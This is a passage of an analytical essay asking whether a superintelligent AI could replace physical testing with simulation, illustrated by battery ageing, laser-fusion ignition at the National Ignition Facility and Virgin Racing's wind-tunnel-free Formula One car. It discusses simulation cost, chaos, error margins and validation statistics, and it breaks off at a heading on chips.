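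Atomic jumps in many solids are a partial exception. An atom vibrates in one place for a long time before it jumps to another. Once it has settled, its chance of jumping in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been there. The probability that it is still in place after a time t is e^(−kt), where k is the rate of jumping. A thousand computers that each simulate a nanosecond of the motion of a separate copy of the atom are therefore as likely to produce a jump as one computer that simulates a microsecond.

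ParSplice, the method Swinburne describes, uses this to build one long history from many short ones. The computers produce thousands of short segments, each beginning and ending in a settled state, and the program joins two segments when one ends in the state where the other begins. It has to predict which starting states it will need, so it works best for systems that keep returning to the same few states. For suitable materials, it has produced histories microseconds long with almost no wasted computing.

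Some of a battery's side reactions are rare events of this sort, so the AI could estimate their rates by using many computers at once. But the reactions leave a layer of products on the electrode, and later reactions happen on that layer. Because the surface keeps changing, a method that relies on returning to familiar states will help less.

Other methods add artificial forces that make rare events happen sooner, then correct the result. Swinburne warns that the correction can be very difficult and often needs detailed knowledge of the system. Perez and colleagues make a similar complaint about methods for simulating long timescales in general. A superintelligence seems likely to make more progress by improving these methods than by speeding up processors, since the methods mostly lack expert judgement about each new material.

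### The cost of accuracy

Molecular dynamics needs a rule for the forces between atoms, and those forces come from electrons. Physicists have known the relevant equation, Schrödinger's, since 1926, but solving it exactly for a real material is impossible. The solution assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a program allows each electron 10 positions in each of three dimensions, N electrons have 10^(3N) arrangements. With 28 electrons, about as many as one molecule of table salt has, that makes 10⁸⁴ numbers. This is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so even a superintelligence could not store the solution.

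Physicists use approximations instead. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. But physicists have to approximate one term in the equations, which describes how electrons affect one another beyond their average repulsion. The computing time for the usual form of DFT grows as N³. A method called GW models the interactions in more detail and is more accurate for many electronic properties, but its computing time grows as N⁴.

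The difference matters a great deal for large systems. Suppose that DFT takes a minute for 100 electrons on a modest 128-core machine and that the two methods differ only in how their cost grows:

| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

Extra computers can share the work of one large calculation, but they don't help much. A million times more computing power would let DFT handle only 100 times as many electrons, and GW about 32 times as many. The results also aren't exact. Even careful GW calculations have missed the band gap, the range of energies that electrons can't have, by 7% to 11% in some simple crystals.

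These computing times are for particular algorithms, and better ones exist for some materials. In many insulators, electrons respond mainly to their immediate surroundings, which allows versions of DFT whose computing time grows only in proportion to N. A superintelligence would very likely find more improvements of this kind.

Machine learning has already improved simulation in two ways. One is by learning the approximate term in density functional theory (DFT) from more accurate calculations on small molecules. Microsoft's Skala, from 2025, predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for useful chemistry, and requires a similar amount of computation to simpler forms of DFT. This improves accuracy without making the calculation much faster.

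The other improvement is to train a model to predict the forces directly, without calculating the electrons. This works so long as the material resembles the model's training data. *UBio-MolFM* (2026) calculates the forces on 108,964 atoms in 4.2 seconds on a single graphics processor, with an accuracy meant to match DFT. By the N³ rule above, ordinary DFT would take tens of thousands of years for that many atoms. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) aims to make such models as fast as the simple hand-made formulas that most long simulations still use.

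The steps still have to run in sequence, though. At 4.2 seconds per step, simulating a nanosecond takes 24 days. The copper simulation on 12,000 computers also used a learned model of the forces, and its record of 149 nanoseconds per day is less than two trillionths of real-time speed. Machine learning has removed much of the computation needed for accuracy, but simulating one second takes as many steps as before.

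Quantum computers could in principle solve the storage problem, because the number of quantum bits they need grows roughly in proportion to the size of the system being simulated. By the end of 2025 they had changed little in practice. Google reported that October that its Willow chip had finished one calculation about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could, but the calculation concerned the behaviour of circuits on the chip. Willow has 105 physical quantum bits, while published estimates of the number needed to simulate a standard test molecule, the part of an enzyme that fixes nitrogen, ranged from about a hundred thousand to several million.

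### What theory rules out

It is easy to overstate some mathematical results that seem to show that no computer could reliably predict events before they happen. In 2001 the physicist David Wolpert proved that no physical computer can be guaranteed to answer correctly every question that could be asked about the universe it belongs to, so none can be guaranteed to predict everything correctly before it happens. The proof is related to the puzzle of asking a machine "Will your answer to this question be no?", which it can't truthfully answer yes or no.

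Wolpert's theorem shows that every predictor must fail on some questions, even with an infinitely fast computer, but it doesn't show that battery ageing is among them. A cell on a test bench doesn't behave differently because of what the AI predicted. A company can also sell a battery without a predictor that is right about everything.

In 2007 Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders proved a "no-fast-forwarding" theorem, that no general method lets a quantum computer simulate every quantum system in fewer steps than some fixed multiple of the time simulated. They described an artificial system whose evolution works out whether a hidden list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quantum computer has to consult at least half the list to find out. A method that could skip ahead would find the answer by consulting less of the list, which is impossible.

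This result covers general methods, which must work for the hardest systems in a broad class. It doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular systems, and physicists know several that allow them, including systems of particles that don't interact. The result also limits how the work grows with simulated time, but it doesn't set the ratio of simulated time to computing time. A computer that simulates one year in a day and ten years in ten days is consistent with the theorem. The theorem also concerns simulating the whole quantum state, which engineers rarely ask about.

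Other arguments come from complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size. For example, finding the lowest-energy state of certain disordered magnets is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This suggests that no fast method works for all such magnets, but only if some NP problems have no fast solution (P ≠ NP), which nobody has proved. Most experts also believe that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate quantum ones, but this is unproved too.

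Such assumptions can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that a computer checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Arguments that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, while P versus NP remains open. Anyone who claims that complexity makes a simulation impossible should therefore say which assumption the claim depends on.

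Even a proof that P and NP differ would matter less for testing than it may seem, because real materials don't solve these hard problems either. Molten glass cools into a disordered solid that is not its lowest-energy state, and a simulation only has to reach the same state. The hardness results also concern the worst cases as problems grow without limit, whereas a battery developer has one cell to design and can avoid materials whose properties are unusually hard to calculate. The 16 years needed to simulate one second of molecular motion are a more serious difficulty. That figure follows from simple arithmetic about one method and relies on no unproved assumption.

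### Asking a narrower question

The carmaker wants to know whether the cell will still hold, say, 80% of its original charge in ten years, not where every atom will be. An AI can look for a method that answers only this question, and such methods can give a larger speedup than any improvement in hardware would.

Take a side reaction in which a molecule has to get over an energy barrier of one electronvolt, a typical size for a slow reaction. At room temperature a standard formula from chemistry, transition-state theory, gives an average wait of about three and a half hours:

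rate ≈ (6 × 10¹² per second) × e^(−barrier ÷ 0.0257 electronvolts)

Simulating this with molecular dynamics would take about 200,000 years if each step took a microsecond to compute. But the formula requires little more than the height of the barrier, which a chemist can find by calculating the molecule's energy at a series of points along its path. This might take a few hundred DFT calculations. At a minute each, they would finish within hours, and an AI could run many of them at once.

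Once the AI has a rate for each important reaction, it can stop following atoms. A model of the whole cell can track a few quantities, such as temperature, remaining charge and the thickness of the layer on the electrode, in one-minute steps. Ten years is about 5.3 million steps. If each step takes a millisecond, the run takes an hour and a half, about 60,000 times faster than real time. The AI could then repeat it for thousands of drivers and climates on separate computers.

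This is a good reply to the argument that simulation must be slow because atoms are slow to simulate, but it works only if the AI has included the right reactions and its rates are close enough. An error of a tenth of an electronvolt in the energy barrier changes the calculated rate by a factor of about fifty, so a battery predicted to last ten years could fail in its first few months. The calculation may also describe a purer material than the one in the factory, where unknown impurities can let the reaction take other routes.

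## How accurate the simulation has to be

A simulation of the battery can go wrong in three ways. It may approximate the laws of physics too crudely, it may lack some fact about the particular cell, or its programmers may have left out an effect that matters. More computing power and better theory can improve an approximation, but someone has to measure a missing fact. Omitted effects cause many of the unforeseen failures that make some physical tests hard to replace.

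### Where the errors come from

The simplest common form of density functional theory treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly. It often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more, a far larger error than GW makes.

Crude results are good enough for many purposes. Chemists looking for a new material can run a rough calculation on thousands of candidates, discard nine in ten, and run slower, more accurate calculations on the rest until only a few remain to make in the laboratory. If the errors are similar for similar materials, a calculation may rank those materials correctly even though every value is inaccurate.

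Setting a warranty requires an accurate estimate of the cell's lifetime. The usual standard of accuracy in chemistry is one kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 electronvolts. In the rate formula above, an error of that size in the energy barrier makes the calculated reaction about 5.4 times too fast or too slow. If one such reaction determines the cell's life, a cell predicted to last ten years might last less than two years or more than fifty. To get the rate right to within 25%, the AI would need to know the barrier to within 0.006 electronvolts, about an eighth of the usual standard.

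Even an AI that could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly couldn't calculate the exact band gap of a particular block of silicon from general knowledge of silicon, because the gap depends on the block's atomic structure, temperature, pressure and impurities. Crystalline silicon has a gap of about 1.1 electronvolts at room temperature, while amorphous silicon, whose atoms are disordered, has a gap closer to 1.7. Other properties are even more sensitive to such details. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with boron cuts the material's electrical resistivity by a factor of several hundred thousand.

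Measuring a fact the simulation lacks is often quick. For example, a factory can measure the water in a battery's electrolyte in minutes. Even a few dozen parts per million can matter, because water reacts with the usual lithium salt to form an acid that attacks the electrodes. But the amount of water varies from batch to batch, and nobody can measure how the future owner of an electric car will drive and charge it. The AI would have to simulate a range of batches and drivers, and predict what fraction of the cells will last.

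In the early 2020s, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada investigated why some lithium-ion cells lost charge while nobody was using them. They traced the loss to the tape that held the electrodes together. It was made of PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, which slowly broke down in the electrolyte and released a molecule that carried charge between the electrodes. A model of every reaction at the electrodes would have missed this unless someone had thought to include the tape. Using a different plastic fixed the problem, but the researchers needed real cells to discover it. A superintelligence might have found it sooner by checking every material in the cell against every other.

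### Errors that keep doubling

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, an initial error e becomes e × 2^(t/d) after t days. Setting that equal to the largest error the user can tolerate gives the time for which a prediction is useful:

prediction horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

Weather is the standard example of a system in which small measurement errors grow until they ruin a prediction. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days, the forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, and an error of 3.2 degrees would make the forecast useless. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for seven and a half days. Starting data ten times more accurate would extend that by only about five days, and data a thousand times more accurate by about fifteen. More computing power wouldn't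 slow the growth of these errors, so even a superintelligence with a perfect model of the atmosphere would need better measurements to forecast further ahead.

These figures are realistic. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used leading global weather models and found that a tenfold reduction in today's starting errors would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. The formula somewhat overestimates the time gained, because errors on the scale of a thunderstorm double within hours. Removing ever smaller errors therefore gains less and less time, and meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

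Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged that limit in 2025. They used the weather that had actually occurred to adjust the starting conditions for GraphCast, a weather model learned from data, and cut its average error at ten days by 86%. Its forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. When they gave the same starting conditions to another learned model, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. The two-week limit may be too low, but the experiment doesn't show how to exceed it in practice, because forecasters can't use next week's weather to correct today's data.

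Chaos matters less when the question is about an average. Climate models project average conditions decades ahead, although nobody can forecast the weather on a given day that far ahead. In a liquid electrolyte, a tiny error in the atoms' positions doubles in roughly a trillionth of a second, yet a simulation can give the right conductivity, which depends on the average motion of many atoms.

Most battery ageing is an average too, because the loss of capacity comes from an enormous number of separate reactions. If the calculated rate is 10% too high, the error in the predicted loss stays at roughly 10% instead of doubling every few days. Failures that start at a single point are harder to predict. A filament of lithium can grow from one electrode to the other and short-circuit the cell, and the AI may be unable to calculate which cell will fail this way, or when. It might still predict how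 many cells in a million will fail. That would be enough to set a warranty, but assessing fire risk would require accurate predictions of very rare events.

Limits like these have led some people to doubt that a superintelligence could predict the world much better than we can. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks that uncertainty eventually builds up until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He cites a forecasting project whose best participants predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. He also argues that an AI doesn't have to plan everything in advance. Chess experts can't calculate a winning strategy from the first move,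 but they beat novices by responding better to each position.

This is a good argument that an AI could outdo people in a contest, where it only has to predict better than they do. But a battery has to last ten years however bad everyone else's predictions are. Responding to events also takes as long as the events do, and a fault in a cell may take months to appear. In one of Sotala's own examples, an economist expected Polish unemployment to rise from below 1% to perhaps 10% after the country adopted a market economy. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was more reluctant to close unproductive plants than he had assumed. He could add that reluctance to his next model, but he had to wait for real events to learn about it. Sotala thinks an AI could learn a great deal from existing records and from fields such as mathematics, though he accepts that physics would probably need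 new experiments.

### When several predictions must all be right

A new battery works only if several predictions are right, such as that the electrolyte will remain stable, the electrodes won't crack, and the seals will hold. If n predictions are independent and each has probability p of being right, the probability that all of them are right is pⁿ. With five predictions, that is 59% if each has a 90% chance of being right, and 3% if each has a 50% chance. For a 90% chance that all five are right, each would need a chance of about 98%.

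Someone can misuse this calculation to make almost any forecast look absurd by dividing the forecast into enough assumptions and giving each one even odds. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent, and predictions from one simulator usually aren't. If the simulator has the electrolyte's chemistry right, it is more likely to be right about the electrode reactions too, so the chance that everything works is higher than the product of the separate probabilities.

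Redundancy makes a device more likely to work. Suppose a device has two independent versions of each part, either of which is sufficient. If each version has a 90% chance of working, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the two works, and a 95% chance that five such pairs all work. An AI can also prepare several complete designs. If five designs each have an independent 50% chance of working, there is a 97% chance that at least one works, though someone has to test them to find out which.

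Here shared errors hurt rather than help. If all five designs rely on the same wrong reaction rate, they may all fail. A car's battery pack may tolerate the loss of a few cells, but an unforeseen side reaction would affect every cell. Varying the designs' chemistry or the simulators' methods would give the AI more protection than adding copies of the same part.

### How a search finds the simulator's mistakes

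A large search creates a further problem, because the design with the best predicted result may have only the most favorable error. Suppose, for illustration, that all 300,000 designs that General Motors simulated would really last eight years, and that the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. The best-looking design would then have a predicted life of about 12.6 years, although it would last no longer than the others.

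Real designs differ, so some of the winner's apparent advantage is usually genuine. If the true lives also follow a bell curve, the expected true life of a design is:

average life + (predicted life − average life) × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true lives and e that of the errors. If both are one year, the best of the 300,000 will have a predicted life of about 14.5 years and really last about 11.3 on average. Half the apparent gain is an illusion, but the search has still found a much better battery than the typical one. A carmaker who needs ten years would probably be satisfied. One who had promised fourteen would not.

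The bell curve is a favourable assumption, because simulators are often least accurate for unusual designs, where nobody has checked them, and a search for the highest prediction can easily end among those designs. In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to create programs for braking aircraft that land on carriers. The programs soon got nearly perfect scores, even with heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so it recorded the force as zero. In the simulation the aircraft stopped gently, but that force would have wrecked a real one. Joel Lehman and colleagues later retold the case in a collection of surprises from digital evolution.

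Feldt's error was easy to spot, and a superintelligence would know to look for that kind of bug. A reaction rate that is three times too low for one rare combination of materials would be much harder to notice, because the battery's predicted performance would be excellent but still plausible. The AI could lower the risk by recalculating the best designs with a different method and by rejecting designs unlike any that people have measured. But rejecting unfamiliar designs would also exclude some of the most original ones, which forecasters of rapid progress are counting on.

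### Designs that are easy to predict

Engineers have always coped with imperfect predictions largely by choosing designs that tolerate errors. If a calculation might be wrong by 10%, they can add a margin of 50% and leave scientists to explain the error. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of his 1986 book on nanotechnology, gives the example of a suspension bridge. The designer doesn't need to know exactly how much stress a cable will be under or how much would break it, as long as the first is certainly smaller.

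Drexler's argument for design-ahead concerns the products of assemblers, the machines that would build things in molecular nanotechnology. He thought engineers could use simulated molecules to produce many designs that would work when first built, if they left enough margin for inaccuracies and prepared alternatives. Once the first assembler existed, years of design work might turn into hardware very suddenly.

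Drexler supports this with Leonardo da Vinci's record. Leonardo drew ball bearings about three hundred years before people used them, and a chain drive that nobody built for almost as long. These designs were sound because they depended on geometry and leverage, which he understood. His flying machines could never have worked as described, because without a science of aerodynamics he couldn't calculate the forces on a wing. Drexler thinks we know more about molecules than Leonardo's contemporaries knew about steel. He adds that molecular machines have another advantage, because atoms of a given kind are identical and don't vary in quality from batch to batch.

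Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical calculator, is another success for design without a full prototype. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that could copy themselves, recounts that Babbage demonstrated a 2,000-part section in 1832 and that historians built a complete working engine in 1991. The survey also suggests that Babbage could have made his later and more ambitious Analytical Engine, a programmable computer, much easier to build. Electrical relays already existed in the 1830s, and the survey says a systematic search of possible designs might have led him to use them. A superintelligence would be good at such searches, and could look for designs that are easy to simulate as well as build.

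All these machines have slow, rigid parts whose behaviour people understood well, so they are weaker evidence about molecular machines, whose designs all depend on approximations of quantum mechanics. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the technical case for Drexler's proposals. By Drexler's account, it found that properties such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments to accompany the models. Building with identical atoms removes most of the uncertainty about raw materials, but it is still uncertain how a complicated arrangement of those atoms will behave.

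Drexler later used the term "exploratory engineering" for working out what known physical law permits, whether or not anyone can build it yet. Hanson, who ran the 1998 discussion of the singularity, admires this work. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he agrees that physics allows advanced nanotechnology and expects few of Drexler's technical conclusions to be badly wrong. But he objects that the method gives little indication of how soon the technology will arrive. A sound final design doesn't show how long people will take to develop the intermediate tools, and he sees no argument from Drexler that this will happen suddenly. He guessed that the world had gone 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years, which suggested one to three more centuries.

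That guess assumes human researchers, so we can't use it to settle what a superintelligence would do. Hanson's main objection doesn't depend on that guess. Even if the AI has a perfect design for a product that only an assembler can make, it still needs a working assembler, and probably several generations of cruder working machines before that. Large margins are easiest to build in when the tools are good. The first crude machines may have little strength or precision to spare, so their simulations may have to be more accurate than those of later machines.

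### Getting it right the first time

People who expect a superintelligence to succeed at its first attempts argue that human engineers' reliance on prototypes is a poor guide to what it would need. Engineers build prototypes early because doing so usually costs less than the thinking needed to do without them. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster could put a century of thought into a prototype in about five weeks, and could build in far more redundancy than a human engineer would. It could also divide the object into modules, test small pieces instead of the whole, and use every result to improve the simulator for later designs.

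Sceptics reply that a century of thought can't replace missing information. Scientific papers often describe methods vaguely, contain copying errors and omit failed experiments, so a simulator that relies on them will have gaps. Sceptics expect that a humanoid robot designed entirely in simulation would be unable to move at first, because its joints, motors and sensors all depend on one another. Even a robot that walks well might lose a fight against another robot whose tactics nobody had simulated.

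The prediction about walking is probably too pessimistic. In 2024 Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues reported that a controller trained entirely in simulation could make a real humanoid robot walk outdoors without further training. They had varied the simulated conditions during training so that the controller would tolerate errors. But the robot's makers had already built and tested it in the usual way. The experiment shows that one difficult part of a robot can work the first time, but it doesn't show that a whole new robot would.

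Both sides could be right about different objects. Redundancy and extra thought help most when the designer knows what might fail and roughly how often, and much less against an effect that nobody has included in the simulation. Modules help with both known failures and omitted effects, provided that the faults appear in the separate pieces. The battery tape's fault might not have, since the plastic was harmless until it was inside a cell with the electrolyte.

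### What the battery would require

If the carmaker needs the cell to last ten years and the simulator's estimate could be wrong by a factor of f, the cell can skip the ageing test only if its predicted life is at least 10 × f years. With the usual chemical standard, f is 5.4, so the predicted life has to be at least 54 years. If the AI could reduce f to 1.5, a predicted 15 years would be enough.

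People who expect simulation to replace the ageing test therefore have to assume that some affordable cell has a margin this large, and that the AI can identify it. They don't have to assume the AI can predict the life of every cell. The AI could choose materials whose side reactions are slow and well understood, or limit the voltage to slow them further. It could also specify a cell with 25% more capacity than the car needs, so that the driver still has the full range after the cell loses a fifth of its capacity. These choices would make the battery heavier or more expensive, so a carmaker might prefer to wait a year for test results that allow a lighter one.

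Sceptics have to assume that no acceptable cell has enough margin, or that nobody can know how large the simulation error f is without testing. The first assumption seems doubtful for a modest improvement on a familiar battery, but more plausible for a new chemistry that has to compete on weight and price. The second is harder for the AI to overcome, because it can estimate the error from its approximations and from variation in materials, but not from a reaction the simulation leaves out.

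## Checking a simulator against the world: four engineering cases

By testing real cells, the AI can discover reactions that its simulation omits, because they occur in a real cell whether or not anybody has thought of them. If the cells lose charge faster than the AI predicted, something in its simulation is missing or wrong. If the numbers agree, how much the AI can conclude depends on how carefully it made the comparison.

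### How to validate a simulation

The AI first has to choose the quantity it will check. For the battery, that might be the share of its original capacity that a cell still has after six months of daily use at 25 °C. The closer this quantity is to what the carmaker wants to know, the better.

Next, the AI should record its prediction before anyone takes the measurement. Most simulators contain numbers that their makers can adjust, such as reaction rates, and with enough of these a simulator can match almost any known results. This adjustment, called calibration, usually improves the simulator, but the measurements used for it can't also show that the simulator is right.

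When the results arrive, the AI has to allow for errors in the measurement as well as in the prediction. If these errors are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations m and s, then about 95% of the time the difference should be no larger than:

largest expected difference = 2 × √(s² + m²)

Suppose the AI predicts that the cells will hold 96% of their charge, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the engineers measure 94%, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula allows a difference of about 1.2 points. These results differ by 2, so the simulation probably has a wrong rate or is missing a reaction.

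Finally, the AI should state the conditions under which it has shown that the simulator agrees with measurements. A simulator that passes this test for one chemistry, at 25 °C, for six months might still fail for another chemistry, in a Norwegian winter or in year nine. Checking its predictions for year nine takes calendar time, as Kelly said, unless somebody already has the data.

A single success is weak evidence. If a simulator is right about all n designs that engineers test, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it would be wrong about no more than roughly 3 ÷ n of similar designs. After 30 successes, it might still be wrong about one design in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 successes without a failure.

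The rule applies only to similar designs, and people usually call a technology new because its materials, size or operating conditions differ from those of earlier ones. Even a design that differs only slightly can fall outside the tested range on at least one property. Suppose 20 properties of a cell affect its ageing, and a new design has a 90% chance of staying within the tested range on each. If the properties are independent, the design has only a 12% chance of staying within range on all 20.

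A simulator can still be right outside its tested range. When the first probes went to the Moon in 1959, engineers had no earlier flight to check their calculations against. They could still calculate the route because it depended on gravity, and astronomers had been checking the law of gravity against the planets for more than two centuries. An AI that wants to skip a test therefore has to work out whether the result depends on any untested physics, which is sometimes hard to know in advance.

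### Laser fusion

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse and release energy. The facility's best-known goal was ignition, which means getting more energy from fusion than the lasers put in.

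*Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports that physicists had predicted ignition would take about one megajoule of laser energy. The facility's laser can deliver about twice that. Construction began in 1997. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed a plan to reach ignition by 2010. *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the government's auditors at GAO, gives a later target of 2012.

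By December 2012 the team had imploded 37 capsules of frozen fuel and ignited none. The laser worked very well, but the pressure in the fuel was only a third to a half of what had been predicted. *The National Ignition Facility*, by the facility's director (Moses, 2012), put the highest yield at about 2.5 kilojoules of fusion energy, roughly a seven-hundredth of the energy the laser could deliver by then.

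Laser Focus World's *LASER FUSION* attributes the mismatch to the simulation programs' origin in thermonuclear weapons work. A capsule a couple of millimetres across was well outside the range in which weapons scientists had checked the programs. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) identifies the interaction of laser light with the hot, electrically charged gas inside the cylinder as a particular concern, and calls the programs' treatment of it "poorly validated". Nuclear News' *What’s next for the inertial confinement fusion effort?* (2013) reports that capsule material also mixed into the fuel and cooled it, much more than the models had predicted.

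One cause, much like the tape in the Dalhousie batteries, was the tent, a very thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place inside the cylinder. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later analysis of a shot from March 2012. In a simulation of a perfectly symmetrical implosion, the capsule produced 3.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons, about 80 times as many as the real one. Adding only the tent cut the simulated yield by a factor of 15. A three-dimensional simulation with all the known imperfections came within about 45% of the measurement. This explains the failure well, but the physicists already knew the measured yield when they ran the simulation, so it is much weaker evidence that they could have predicted a new shot.

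The team spent the next decade changing the design and trying again. They altered the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, and then made the capsules larger. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. Repeat shots with the same design varied widely, because small defects in the capsule and small errors in the laser's delivery had large effects.

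The repeat shots were disappointing, but they supplied the data that the simulations had lacked. For each shot, the team worked out which combinations of imperfections would explain the measurements. They combined the results into a statistical model of what tends to go wrong, then applied the same imperfections to simulations of the next design. They estimated that design's chance of ignition as the share of simulated shots that ignited. This required around a million evaluations, so they trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations to imitate the slower program.

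On 5 December 2022, a shot with a slightly thicker capsule and 2.05 megajoules of laser energy released 3.15 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the team had predicted a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design, and had shown its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Kustowski and colleagues put the chances at 48% and 7%, respectively.

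*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure, more than 70%, and also describes it as a prediction made before the experiment. The difference probably comes from later changes to the model's physics, which raised the figure from 50% to 70%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. At the press conference that month, the laboratory's director also spoke of a "better than 50%" chance, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The team's advance forecast therefore seems to have been about even odds.

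One success after a forecast of even odds is not much evidence for a model. The team's yield forecast is more impressive, because they expected two to three times the yield of the 2021 shot and got 2.3 times. Kelli Humbird, who worked on the forecast, told the laboratory's writers that "one good prediction doesn’t validate a model" and that she hoped to repeat the success in 2023. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy agreed with the predictions.

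By then, other experts had become too pessimistic. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns* put current estimates of the energy needed for ignition at 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model. Five months later, the team achieved ignition with about 2 megajoules.

Ignition came ten years after the 2012 target. An AI with better models and far more computing power could probably have avoided some of that delay. The physics of the tent was not new, so the AI could have simulated the capsule and tent together in three dimensions before anyone fired the laser. It would also have had good reason to distrust programs that people had checked mainly against bomb tests.

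But it would still have needed measurements of how the light scattered in the cylinder and how much the capsules varied. FedScoop reports that Annie Kritcher, the principal designer, considered capsule defects the main influence on performance. The laboratory finds them by X-raying each capsule, and no simulation can show which defects a particular capsule has.

The decade went mostly on preparing shots, understanding them and deciding what to change. The physics itself is fast, unlike battery ageing. A laser pulse lasts about ten billionths of a second, but the facility fires only about ten full-scale shots a year. A superintelligence could do the thinking much faster, though 40 shots would still take four years unless it also found a way to prepare them faster.

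### A racing car without a wind tunnel

Racing teams usually test the shape of a new car by blowing air over a scale model in a wind tunnel. In February 2010, Virgin Racing, a new Formula One team, presented a car it had designed without this step. According to the team's announcement, *THE VR-01* (2010), technical director Nick Wirth had used only computational fluid dynamics (CFD), in which a program divides the air around the car into small cells and calculates how the air flows between them.

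Wirth was sure this method was the future of the sport. He had already succeeded with it in American sports car racing, but RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010) described it as unproven in Formula One. A Formula One car's wheels are outside its bodywork and stir up the air around them, so good predictions for sports cars with covered wheels only partly validated the method for Formula One.

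His rivals were sceptical. Adrian Newey, whose Red Bull car won that year's championship, called CFD a very powerful tool but thought teams still needed wind tunnels (Autosport's *Newey doubts CFD-only designs*). Tony Fernandes, who ran the new Lotus team, said, "You've got to have a wind tunnel" (SHINE's *Virgin's chief designer has no time for tunnel vision*).

There is a good reason for their doubts. The eddies around a racing car range from metres across to about a hundredth of a millimetre. To calculate all of them, a program needs roughly this many points:

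points ≈ (speed × length ÷ viscosity)^(9/4)

The expression in brackets is the Reynolds number, where viscosity means the air's viscosity divided by its density. For a five-metre car at 80 metres per second, it is about 27 million, so the program needs around 5 × 10¹⁶ points. Storing one number for each point would take dozens of times the memory of the Frontier supercomputer. CFD programs therefore replace the small eddies with approximate formulas, whose constants researchers set using experiments. Wirth's team did no wind-tunnel tests, but it still relied on other people's physical tests.

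The car took ten months to make, according to RNZ's *Virgin car takes to the track* (2010). Virgin finished last in the 2010 constructors' championship, and the car's problems included a fuel tank that was too small. The team designed its second car in the same way, and that car never started higher than the tenth row in the first six races of 2011. Virgin and Wirth then parted, according to AIwire's *Virgin’s CFD Experiment Loses Momentum* (2011), and the team had lost about a season and a half to the experiment.

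This is poor evidence that simulation can't replace a wind tunnel, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A wind tunnel wouldn't have revealed that the fuel tank was too small. The team was also new, and its 2010 budget was 45 million euros, which Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?* calls tiny compared with those of the leading teams. Fernandes's Lotus team scored no points that season either. A fair comparison would need two teams with the same money and experience, only one of which used a tunnel.

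An AI would surely have avoided the mistake with the tank, because that took only some arithmetic and a reliable figure for the engine's fuel consumption, which engineers can measure on a test bench in hours. With better formulas for turbulence, the AI might have improved the car's shape too, but it would have needed to measure the airflow around an open-wheeled car to know whether the formulas were better. A wind tunnel gives such measurements quickly once the model is ready. Wirth's method mainly saved money, so even if it had succeeded completely, we would have learned little about how much time simulation can save.

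### Chips that work the first time

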